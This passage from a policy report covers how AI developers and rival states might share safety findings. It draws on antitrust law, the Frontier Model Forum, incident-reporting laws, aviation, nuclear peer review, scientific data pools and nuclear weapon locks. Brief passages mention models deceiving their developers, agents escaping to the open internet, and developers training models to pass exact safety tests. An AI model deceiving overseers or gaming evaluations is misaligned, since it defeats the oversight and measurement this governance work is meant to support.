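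An agreement to stop work on a dangerous model could count as a restriction of output. Felstead applies antitrust law to four versions of a pause. A company that stops by itself under public pressure runs little risk, because it has made no agreement. Rivals that sign a contract to stop together run a considerable risk. In the third version, each company hires the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed a test. This still looks like a joint restraint, although the auditor's independence would give the companies a better argument in court. The fourth version, a pause required by law, breaks no antitrust rule.

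Exchanging findings is safer because it leaves each company free to sell what it likes, but it still carries some risk. ProMarket notes that the Justice Department regards an exchange of information as a possible antitrust violation even without price-fixing. ProMarket gives the example of Project Glasswing, in which about 40 large firms share technical data and get access to an advanced model that helps them secure their systems. Competitors outside the group could complain of a boycott.

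Official guidance has been limited. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to Epstein Becker & Green's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance*. The U.S. Department of Justice listed data sharing among the possible topics.

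AI companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of already making an illegal agreement to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

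Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too. One noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. But many wanted guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Such letters would suit the exchange of safety findings well, because companies could describe exactly what they planned to share.

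In early December Ferguson attended a meeting at which six companies agreed safety deadlines with the White House. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, though the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Ferguson's presence suggests that enforcers do not object to all joint safety work. But it gives the companies no legal protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal official approval does not excuse an illegal agreement.

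### What the companies tell each other

Competition law has not stopped the largest American developers from exchanging some findings. They do it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit launched in July 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement that covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

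- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, its director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, is not a member, and neither are France's Mistral, any Chinese developer or any government. Microsoft can therefore learn through the Forum about a jailbreak that works on every model, while DeepSeek, the British institute and its American counterpart are not told.

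Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, evaluations and incident response plans. One permitted use is generating training data to fix a known weakness. The history of RLHF showed that this kind of training can also improve a product, so a company would struggle to prove that a competitor had used the material for a purpose that isn't permitted.

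The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the channel to develop test data for questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum planned to try the exchange with other leading AI companies next. It credits the agreement with concrete improvements but has published no count of warnings sent or flaws fixed, so outsiders must rely on the account of a body that its members support.

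The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against rules that turn a voluntary exchange into a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less, starting with near misses. The argument suits the Forum's members, who would prefer fewer duties, but aviation regulators, who have no such interest, accepted a similar argument decades ago.

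### What the law makes them disclose

The new AI laws concentrate on serious incidents and published safety plans.

| Law | Report of a serious incident | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | To the AI Office without undue delay; within 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | Summary of training data |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Safety framework, a report on each new model, and yearly anonymised summaries of incidents from 2027 |
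| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | To the state within 72 hours | Safety framework |

A similar law takes effect in Illinois in January 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. California lets companies black out trade secrets in what they publish and exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

These laws require companies to report some disasters to an authority, but they would capture few near misses. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's mostly requires death or injury, though it also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The British tests of July 2026 would probably fall outside both definitions. None of the laws requires a company to warn a competitor that is about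 to make the same mistake.

### How airlines share their failures

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

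Aviation has rules for learning from crashes. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, investigators aim to prevent accidents and do not assign blame. The country where the aircraft came down leads the investigation. The countries where it was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, may take part even if they are rivals. In the United States, victims cannot use the accident board's report as evidence in a claim for damages, so companies can help investigators with less fear that the findings will be used against them in court.

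The 1974 crash led the United States to collect reports of near misses as well. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. NASA runs the system because it cannot punish anyone. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

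Airlines also pool data from ordinary flights. An airline that sees a few false ground warnings at one airport cannot tell whether its own pilots or the approach route is at fault. If every airline's aircraft record the same warnings there, the route is more likely to be the cause. In 2007 the FAA and the industry created a system called ASIAS to make such comparisons, and more than 40 airlines contribute data to it. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, holds the data and removes identifying details, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish airlines.

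The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of regulators and industry, calculated that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. American passenger airlines then went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash. But the team credits new aircraft and regulations along with its own work, and ASIAS began only near the end of the period it measured. The number of confidential reports can't show whether flying has become safer either, because it may rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when people trust the reporting system more.

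Pooling safety data does not prevent accidents if nobody acts on the data or if manufacturers withhold information. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that existing records contained more than 15,000 cases since October 2021 in which helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there, but nobody had acted on the pattern. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had left the automatic system involved out of the pilots' manuals, partly so that airlines would not have to pay for extra training. Airlines could not share information that Boeing had not given them. AI developers, as the makers of their models, could withhold safety information in the same way.

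### How nuclear operators review each other

The nuclear industry also learned from an ignored warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut off cooling water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it did not. Eighteen months later operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with the same type of valve, and half the reactor's core melted.

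American power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. It sends experienced engineers to inspect each plant, grades the plant, and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives. The industry's own insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had slept on duty. The institute, which had criticised the plant privately for years, then took its complaint to the owner's board, and the chief executive soon left.

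The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led nuclear operators to extend this approach across the Cold War divide. In 1983, staff testing a reactor of the same type in Lithuania had found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase its power. The designers knew of the problem, but the instructions at Chernobyl did not account for it. After the disaster, Walter Marshall, head of Britain's state electricity generator, persuaded operators in East and West to form the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It held its founding meeting in Moscow in May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell.

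The members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) are the organisations that run reactors, so an operator can join without a treaty between governments. WANO set up regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, so no operator had to submit to a rival's headquarters. In its first exchanges, staff from Soviet-built plants visited Western ones, and Western staff visited Soviet-built plants. In 1992 WANO introduced peer reviews, in which engineers from other members spend two or three weeks at a plant, watching people work and comparing what they see with agreed standards. They then give the plant a confidential report, which regulators and the public normally do not see.

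Keeping peer reviews confidential makes frank criticism easier but leaves outsiders little data for judging whether the reviews work. In the United States, the typical reactor's automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year in 1980 to one or two by 1990. However, the federal regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies had replaced equipment and retrained staff, so nobody can isolate the effect of peer review. Reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) did not prevent the Fukushima disaster of 2011. They had concentrated on daily operations and paid less attention to whether a plant's design could withstand a large tsunami. WANO afterwards added design and emergency planning to its reviews and promised to review every plant at least every four years.

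### Which of these conditions AI companies have

Airlines and nuclear operators shared information about their failures because several conditions made it in their interest to do so, and only some of those conditions apply to AI companies.

| Condition | Airlines | Nuclear operators | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts all | Partly | Strongly | Partly |
| Insurers reward safety | Partly | Yes, through premiums | Hardly |
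| A regulator can stop operations | Yes | Yes | In the EU; in the US only by improvised means |
| The technology is old and widely understood | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety methods give little competitive advantage | Mostly | Yes | No |

Companies' reputations were most closely linked in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators believed that another accident anywhere in the United States could close every plant, which gave them a reason to share safety information. Most American power companies at the time had regional monopolies and could not take each other's customers. AI developers have a similar reason to share safety research, because an AI disaster might bring severe laws for the whole industry. But their customers can change suppliers quickly, so a developer may also profit from a competitor's scandal.

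Insurers have so far tended to avoid AI risks rather than price them. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers lack the decades of claims that would show which precautions justify a discount, and better incident records would help fill that gap.

A strong regulator supports private sharing because companies know it will step in if the sharing fails. Resolving the Peach Bottom case required both a private institute that embarrassed the managers and a public body that could close the plant. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can fine and expel its members, and federal law requires most brokers to join. An AI body that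 developers could leave at will would have much less power.

The maturity of nuclear technology is the hardest condition to reproduce in AI. A lesson about a reactor valve stays useful for decades and gives no competitor an advantage, whereas a lesson about a new AI model may reveal how its developer trained it and may be out of date within months. The best candidates for sharing are therefore the routines around the models, such as how staff isolate a test machine, who may switch off a filter, and how quickly someone notices that an agent has reached the open internet. These change more slowly than the models, and WANO's reviewers began with the equivalent routines at power plants. American and Chinese developers could compare routines without exchanging weights or training methods, although each would first need its own government's permission.

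## Pooling scientific data between rival states

Rival governments have sometimes pooled their scientific measurements in a common archive. Each state measures on its own territory and deposits the results in an agreed format for every member to use. Pooling requires less of a state than joint research does, because no one has to admit foreign specialists to a laboratory. It also usually gives away less know-how than handing over a technique, as an American scientist did with a polio vaccine in the 1950s. The longest-running pools are in geophysics, weather forecasting and influenza.

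### The International Geophysical Year

During the International Geophysical Year (IGY), which ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958, scientists from 67 countries recorded auroras, earthquakes, ocean currents, gravity and much else on a common schedule. The organisers invited the Soviet Union in September 1952, when Soviet scientists had almost no part in international scientific bodies. *Aspects of the Soviet IGY* (Bulkeley, 2008) found that senior figures in Moscow avoided taking a position until Stalin had died, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences accepted only in March 1954. The Soviet Union ran 223 of the project's 2,456 stations, second only to the United States, which ran 558.

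The organisers resolved that scientists in every country should have access to all the observations. They also feared losing the records, because the Second World War had destroyed much of the data from a similar project in 1932, according to NOAA's *Rockets, Radar, and Computers*. They therefore set up duplicate archives called World Data Centers, with one in the United States, one in the Soviet Union, and a third spread across Western Europe, Japan and Australia. *Communicating Science in the Sputnik Era* (Walsh, 2001) describes a plan in which the American centre would collect records from the Americas and the Soviet centre would collect those from everywhere else. The two would then exchange copies so that each held the whole archive.

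The Soviet archive was never complete. Countries could choose whether to send their records to Moscow as well as to a Western centre, and in many subjects fewer than half sent them to Moscow. Soviet scientists shared their own routine data generously. A survey for the American organisers in May 1959 found their deposits above the world average in several subjects, but weak on auroras and glaciers and unsatisfactory on rockets and satellites. In 1960 the Moscow centre published a tally of everything it had sent and received. The tally listed nothing for rockets and satellites, although the centre was responsible for both.

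Both countries limited what they shared about their rockets because the rockets were adapted from missiles. At a meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 October 1957, delegates shortened the form on which countries would report their launches. The Soviet delegate then announced that for geophysical rockets his country would describe only the experiments and their containers. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. James Van Allen, who led the main American team studying radiation in space, also told Walsh that he could not discuss how the rockets performed or the electronics that sent back the data.

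The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed whether a country that recorded signals from another's satellite had to hand over the recording, which was of little use without the satellite's code. According to one well-known account, the Soviet Union missed a major discovery because of its secrecy. Sputnik 2 carried a radiation detector in November 1957, and Australian scientists recorded its signals over the southern hemisphere. Moscow would not give them the code, so they kept the recordings. In May 1958, Van Allen announced that belts of radiation surround the Earth. Bulkeley reports that Van Allen did not think his team owed its lead to the Soviet shortage of foreign data. In May 1960, Van Allen sent a telegram to Moscow asking for the code of a new Sputnik and offering his tape in return.

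Both sides also held back ocean data. In March 1958 a Soviet working group decided to send abroad only observations officially made for the IGY and to have the Moscow centre file all others separately. The US Navy had kept its ocean depth measurements secret after the war, as the historian Naomi Oreskes explains in Live Science's *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades*.

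All 13 of the IGY's subjects had direct military uses, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. For example, a CIA (1957) paper noted that missile guidance required gravity measurements from the entire Earth. Both militaries still allowed some exchange. One station's reading revealed very little, and the organisers based their case on this. They distinguished "basic data", single readings that they said had no value without context, from "final products" such as reports, which a government could still classify. The argument had a weakness, because anyone with enough readings could write the report, but it gave scientists a way to propose an exchange that officials could accept.

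Staff at the American and Soviet centres counted every item they sent and received. The Soviet staff regularly told their superiors that the Soviet Union was receiving more than it sent, which helped keep the exchange going. But counting items rewarded volume, and both centres piled up film and paper that they had no good way to search. Scientists at the time did not use most of it.

### Weather data

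Weather services have exchanged readings since the nineteenth century, because a country's weather usually comes from beyond its borders. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, has organised the exchange since the early 1950s. Stations take readings at the same hours and put them into a standard code, and national services pass them on through a shared network. Large forecasting centres feed the readings into computer models and send the results back. Two of the three world centres chosen in the 1960s were in Washington and Moscow, and they kept exchanging data throughout the Cold War.

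Each country has an incentive to share accurate weather readings, because they improve the forecast for its own territory, even if a foreign centre produces it. Forecasting centres also tend to catch false readings, because they compare each one with nearby readings and with the previous forecast.

Weather data has little military value in peacetime but becomes valuable in war. Governments treated weather reports as secrets during the Second World War. In October 1943 a German submarine crew secretly set up an automatic weather station in Labrador because Germany could no longer get readings from that side of the Atlantic.

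By the early 1990s, commercial competition threatened the exchange of weather data more than political rivalry did. Several European weather services had started to sell data and forecasts to cover their costs. The American government gave its data away, including what it received from abroad. A private company could therefore obtain a European service's readings through the United States and use them to compete for that service's customers.

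WMO's *Resolution 40 (Cg-XII)*, a compromise the members reached in 1995, divides data into two classes. Members "shall" provide essential data without charge or conditions. These include six-hourly readings from basic land stations, all available reports from ships and aircraft, and severe weather warnings. Together they should describe the atmosphere at a scale of about 200 kilometres. Members "should" also provide additional data, but they may forbid others to re-export it for commercial purposes. Researchers and teachers get both classes free for non-commercial work.

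The resolution also covers products made from the data. A weather service may distribute forecasts from a global model freely, whatever conditions applied to the readings used in the model. But if a user could easily recover the original readings from a product, the product carries the same restrictions as the readings. If a foreign user breaks a service's conditions, the service may stop supplying its additional data to that user's country. The resolution provides no such penalty for essential data, so a commercial dispute should not leave anyone without storm warnings.

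Resolution 40 did not cover river data, although upstream states often know about a flood before their neighbours do, and it let each government decide how much to provide beyond the minimum. In October 2021 the WMO adopted a single policy for weather, climate, water, oceans and other parts of the Earth system. Members must exchange "core" data freely and should exchange "recommended" data, to which they may attach conditions. Digital Watch's *World Meteorological Organization* attributes the change partly to rapid growth in demand for monitoring and forecasts, and notes that the policy applies to 193 member states and territories.

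In the 2021 reform, the WMO also recognised that some members wanted to contribute data but could not afford to. It set minimum standards for a global network of stations and helped create a fund that pays for stations and their upkeep in the poorest countries. Richer countries have a selfish reason to contribute to the fund, since a missing station in central Africa can make forecasts worse elsewhere.

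### Influenza samples and Indonesia's refusal

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need fresh samples. Since 1952 the World Health Organization (WHO) has run a network of laboratories to supply them. National centres in more than 120 countries collect samples from patients and send some to a few specialised laboratories, now including ones in Atlanta, London, Melbourne, Tokyo and Beijing. Twice a year, experts compare the viruses and recommend which strains the next vaccines should protect against. For half a century, countries shared their samples without a contract.

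Indonesia stopped sending flu viruses to the World Health Organization's surveillance network around the end of 2006, when the H5N1 strain of bird flu was killing more people there than in any other country. Indonesian officials had learned that an Australian company had used one of the viruses they sent to develop an experimental vaccine, and that no one had asked their permission. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that Indonesia supplied viruses for free but would have to pay for the vaccine, if rich countries didn't buy it all first. Her government claimed sovereign rights over the virus under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that gives states control over their genetic resources.

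Critics replied that the refusal endangered everyone, including Indonesians. Without samples, foreign laboratories could not tell whether the virus was evolving to spread more easily between people. Supari also suggested in a 2008 book that the United States might use the samples to make weapons, which American officials denied. Indonesia sent a few samples during the dispute but withheld most.

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries promise to share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. In return, companies that use the WHO's network of flu laboratories pay about half its running costs, or $28 million a year. A vaccine maker that receives samples also signs a contract with the WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it produces, reserve 10% for the WHO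 at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

No flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so the most important promises remain untested. A government facing a pandemic might stop a company on its territory from exporting the doses it owes. The contracts also depend on the transfer of physical samples, but a company can now design a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence, which it may be able to download without signing anything.

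### The unfinished pandemic annex

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 to extend the bargain to other diseases. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it cannot take effect without an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The members missed their first deadline for the annex. On 22 May 2026 they gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The United States, home to several large vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026 and is not part of the talks.

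The main proposals come from African countries and the EU. In the African model, countries or regions keep the samples and the raw genetic data. To get access, a manufacturer must accept the country's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The EU would instead link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with easier access for some users. Both models would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and its genetic sequence, so others can trace where a product came from.

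More than 80 countries want binding contracts from the moment of access. The EU and other industrialised countries warn that such contracts would burden early research and small companies, and might lead users to avoid the system. In September, negotiators agreed broadly on what should happen after a country detects a dangerous pathogen, but not on whether sharing it should be a legal duty. One delegate from a developing country said his side could not accept such a duty while developed countries refused to share benefits early in an outbreak (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

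Pakistan's delegate, speaking for its region in November, best explained what the pandemic annex talks lacked: "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). The November round ended without an agreement, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

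### What keeps a pool going

| Pool | What members deposit | What some have kept back | What contributors get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geophysics, 1957–58 | Routine readings | Rocket and satellite data, some ocean data | Readings from the rest of the world |
| Weather | Basic observations | Commercially valuable extra data | Better forecasts |
| Influenza | Virus samples | H5N1 samples, in Indonesia's case | Strain advice and, since 2011, money and promised vaccine |

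All three pools needed a common format, because readings taken at different hours or in different units are hard to combine. A common format is also useful politically, because members who agree on exactly what belongs in a record also settle in advance what they do not have to reveal. The delegates who shortened the rocket form in 1957 understood this, but they left so little on the form that the pool gained almost nothing.

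In weather and geophysics, rival states needed each other's data because none could measure the whole planet from its own territory. The need was less balanced in influenza, where vaccine makers needed Indonesia's virus samples but the pool did not guarantee Indonesia the vaccine it needed. Contributors to such a pool need something besides data in return, and the 2011 agreement offered them money and promised vaccine doses.

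Members also accepted pooling more readily when each record had little military value. The complete set of gravity records did matter to missile designers, but both superpowers apparently tolerated the exchange because each also gained from the full map. Neither accepted a similar exchange of rocket data, where one detailed record could reveal how good a missile was.

### Would AI incident records qualify?

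Incident records look like the better candidate for an AI data pool, because incidents happen where people use the systems. A bank in São Paulo and a hospital in Lagos may see failures that no tester in London or Beijing has thought of. Serious failures can also be too rare for one country to recognise. As an invented example, suppose that an AI agent deletes a user's files once in every 10,000 tasks, and that a country closely monitors 5,000 tasks. The country has about a 9% chance of seeing the failure at least twice, the minimum it would need to suspect a pattern. If ten such countries use the same model in similar ways and pool their records, they have about a 96% chance.

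Agreeing on a format for incident records is harder. A useful record would have to give the model and its version, the tools it could use, which safeguards were on, what it did, and who noticed. A country that records only actual harm cannot combine its figures with those of a country that also counts near misses. An agreed definition of an incident would therefore make the records comparable, as fixed hours did for the weather services.

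Some governments would need a pool more than others. The developer of a closed model already sees much of how customers around the world use it, so its home government could ask the company instead of joining a pool. A pool would be most useful for open-weight models, because their developers usually cannot see what happens after someone downloads them. Reports about these models are also the easiest to check, since any member can run the same version and try to reproduce the failure. A report about a closed model is much harder to check if the developer has since changed the model.

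Most individual records would have little military value. A rival's army would learn nothing from an account of a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong refund. A large collection is more sensitive, because a rival could use it to learn which hospitals and power companies rely on which models and how those models fail. The gravity data raised the same problem, but the benefit to both sides is less obvious here. Members could reduce the danger by removing the names of users and organisations, as NASA does with pilots' reports. They would also have to leave out working attacks. China's rule on software flaws may already bar its researchers from depositing details of unpublished flaws.

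The pool's survival may depend on what contributors get in return. Countries with many users but no leading developer would supply much of the data, while companies in the United States and China would use it to improve their products. The contributing countries could reasonably object, as Indonesia did, that they were giving away the raw material for something they then had to buy. A bargain like the 2011 one might require companies that use the records to help pay for the contributors' testing institutes, and to tell each contributor when they have fixed the fault it reported. The second promise would cost little and would let contributors see what they were getting in return.

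### Would evaluation results qualify?

A common format for evaluation results is feasible. Several institutes could run the same tests with Britain's free software, and the British and American centres have already tested a Chinese model together. As with the July exercise, however, institutes would need to report the prompts, settings and number of attempts with each score.

Any institute can test an open-weight model for itself, so pooling those results mainly saves money and catches errors. Governments have much more to learn about a rival's closed models, but a closed model's score for hacking or weapons knowledge is close to a measurement of national power, which gives states a reason to withhold it. The American centre tests American models too but, as one would expect, it last published an assessment devoted to one in late 2024. If every state deposited results only on other countries'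 models, the entry for its own would be empty, like the entry for rockets in Moscow's 1960 tally.

Tests of everyday failures are more promising. A test of whether a model gives safe medical advice in Malay has no obvious military use, and Malaysia can build it more cheaply than the United States can. Malaysia also benefits directly, because a developer that uses the test will probably make a product that works better for Malaysians. Rivals could start with such tests, as the weather services began with a short list of essential data and left the rest to each member's judgement.

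### A published test can lose its value

The main objection to pooling AI tests is that publishing a test question can change a model's next score. Geophysicists and meteorologists never faced this problem, because publishing their data does not change what they measure. Questions in an open archive may end up in a model's training data even if nobody means to cheat. The model can then answer from memory, and its score no longer measures ability. A developer under pressure might also train its model to refuse the exact requests in a safety test without making it refuse slightly different ones.

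During the International Geophysical Year, which began in 1957, scientists could deposit individual readings because these were harmless, while governments kept the reports. With AI tests, by contrast, an institute usually has to protect the individual questions, and the summary is safer to release. Members could therefore deposit a description of each test and its scores, and keep the questions at home. Other members would then have to take the scores on trust, which rivals are unlikely to do when a result matters.

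A partial remedy is to share half the questions and keep the other half secret. If a model later scores 90% on the shared half and 60% on the secret half, and the two halves were equally hard, it has probably trained on the shared questions, and the members would know to replace them. Institutes could also release a complete test after retiring it, so that others can check the old results. Both methods require a steady supply of new questions, which a small institute may not be able to produce.

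Incident records lose less of their value when published than test questions do. A developer may fix only the exact fault a record describes and leave similar ones alone, but the record remains true, and another operator can still learn from it. A pool could therefore start with incident records and descriptions of tests, then add full sets of test questions as institutes retire them.

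## Giving a safety technique to a rival

A technique is harder to send than a weather reading, which means the same thing in Moscow and Washington once both use the same code. The recipient of a technique has to make it work with its own staff and equipment, and the instructions may leave out something important.

A technique can be hard to copy from published results alone. Around 1980 a Moscow team led by Vladimir Braginsky reported that a suspended sapphire crystal, once struck, vibrated for an exceptionally long time, which made it attractive for detecting gravitational waves. Western laboratories failed to match the result for almost 20 years and began to doubt it. The sociologist Harry Collins followed a Glasgow group that succeeded in 1999, after the two teams had worked in each other's laboratories. The Scots had to learn, for example, how to grease the thread that held the crystal,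 which one Russian did by running it across the bridge of his nose. Nobody had kept this detail secret, but it hadn't seemed worth writing down.

Such know-how is called tacit knowledge, which people learn only by working together, not from documents. A state that wants a rival to use a safety technique may therefore have to send engineers as well as a report, and engineers on both sides will learn other things in the process.

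### Ding's comparison

*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares American attempts to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Safety technology prevents accidents, and security technology prevents theft and unauthorised use. Ding used historical case studies to trace what each side asked for, what it offered and why the exchange went ahead or failed.

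He found that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. A state can describe a simple device and leave its rival to build one. Complex technology requires close technical cooperation, which takes a high degree of trust because, as Hatz summarises the argument, each side risks exposing sensitive information.

The cases allow two comparisons. Nuclear safety devices were much simpler in the early 1960s than in the 1990s. In the 1990s, Russia and China could both have used similar American help, but Washington trusted them to different degrees. But three countries are too few to rule out other explanations, and the history suggests a couple.

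### A lock for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that blocks the use of a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. The United States developed PALs because it had little physical control over the weapons it had placed with allied forces in Europe. At one German airfield, American inspectors found a loaded aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and an 18-year-old American sentry on the tarmac. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

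In January 1961 Agnew's laboratory was circulating a design for a more dependable safeguard, a coded switch deep inside the weapon that would interrupt the arming circuits until it received the correct signal. A thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass it. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision on 6 June 1962 to buy such devices for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. According to the National Security Archive, officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon and that a mentally ill person might try to fire one.

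The US government wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. He explained what they did and why a nuclear power would want them, but not how to build one. The speech revealed almost nothing about American warheads, and Soviet engineers were capable of designing a coded switch themselves.

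It is much less clear that the speech made Soviet weapons safer. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote that Americans offered Moscow design details in 1971 and that the Soviets weren't interested, because they relied on people watching other people. A former Soviet general, however, implied that his country had technical controls at some point. Although the 1962 disclosure is good evidence that a state can safely describe a simple device, it does little to show that a rival will build one.

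The American military was also slow to install the locks. During a crisis between two NATO members in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many of the weapons in Europe still lacked them, and fitting them took two more years. Commanders had accepted the locks partly because the locks allowed them to spread weapons more widely in a crisis, which shows how safer technology can encourage risk-taking.

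### What Washington refused to share

PALs began as simple switches, but by the 1980s newer types disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes, and some surrounded the warhead with a protective skin that would wreck it if anyone broke through. Fitting such a system requires close knowledge of the warhead, so an American engineer who helped a foreign laboratory would have needed to learn about that laboratory's weapons and might have revealed something about American ones.

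In 1982 Agnew, who had since left Los Alamos, became one of the first Westerners to see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what followed.

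The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a poor reason for refusing to share permissive action links (PALs) with China. It forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but it recognises any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had tested one in 1964. The Clinton administration had a better reason when it decided against sharing PALs with China in the early 1990s. It feared that China would learn too much from them about American weapons, according to a New York Times report quoted in *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007).

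The legal objection was stronger for Pakistan, which did not test a nuclear weapon until 1998 and which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. American officials debated sharing permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, with Pakistan after those tests and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Atomic scientists favoured sharing them, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that it would break the treaty and American law. The Pakistanis also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that could disable their weapons.

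The United States instead spent almost $100 million over six years on a secret programme to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) reports a debate over whether Pakistan's reluctance to reveal critical details had made that help less effective. Each government limited what the other could learn, which fits Ding's argument that complex transfers depend on mutual trust.

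Refusing also had a drawback if the technology was available elsewhere. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suggested to the Energy Department that China might already have received help with PALs from Russia. If they were right, Washington's refusal had not kept PALs from China, and it had removed a reason for regular contact with China's weapons engineers.

### The Russian laboratories after 1991

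As the Soviet Union broke up in late 1991, Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, ran for more than two decades. It helped Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine become free of nuclear weapons by 1996 and helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads in all.

Some of the help was simple, such as the armoured blankets that Nunn–Lugar money bought to protect Russian warheads from gunfire during transport. A soldier can use such a blanket without knowing who designed it and without revealing anything about the warhead to the designer.

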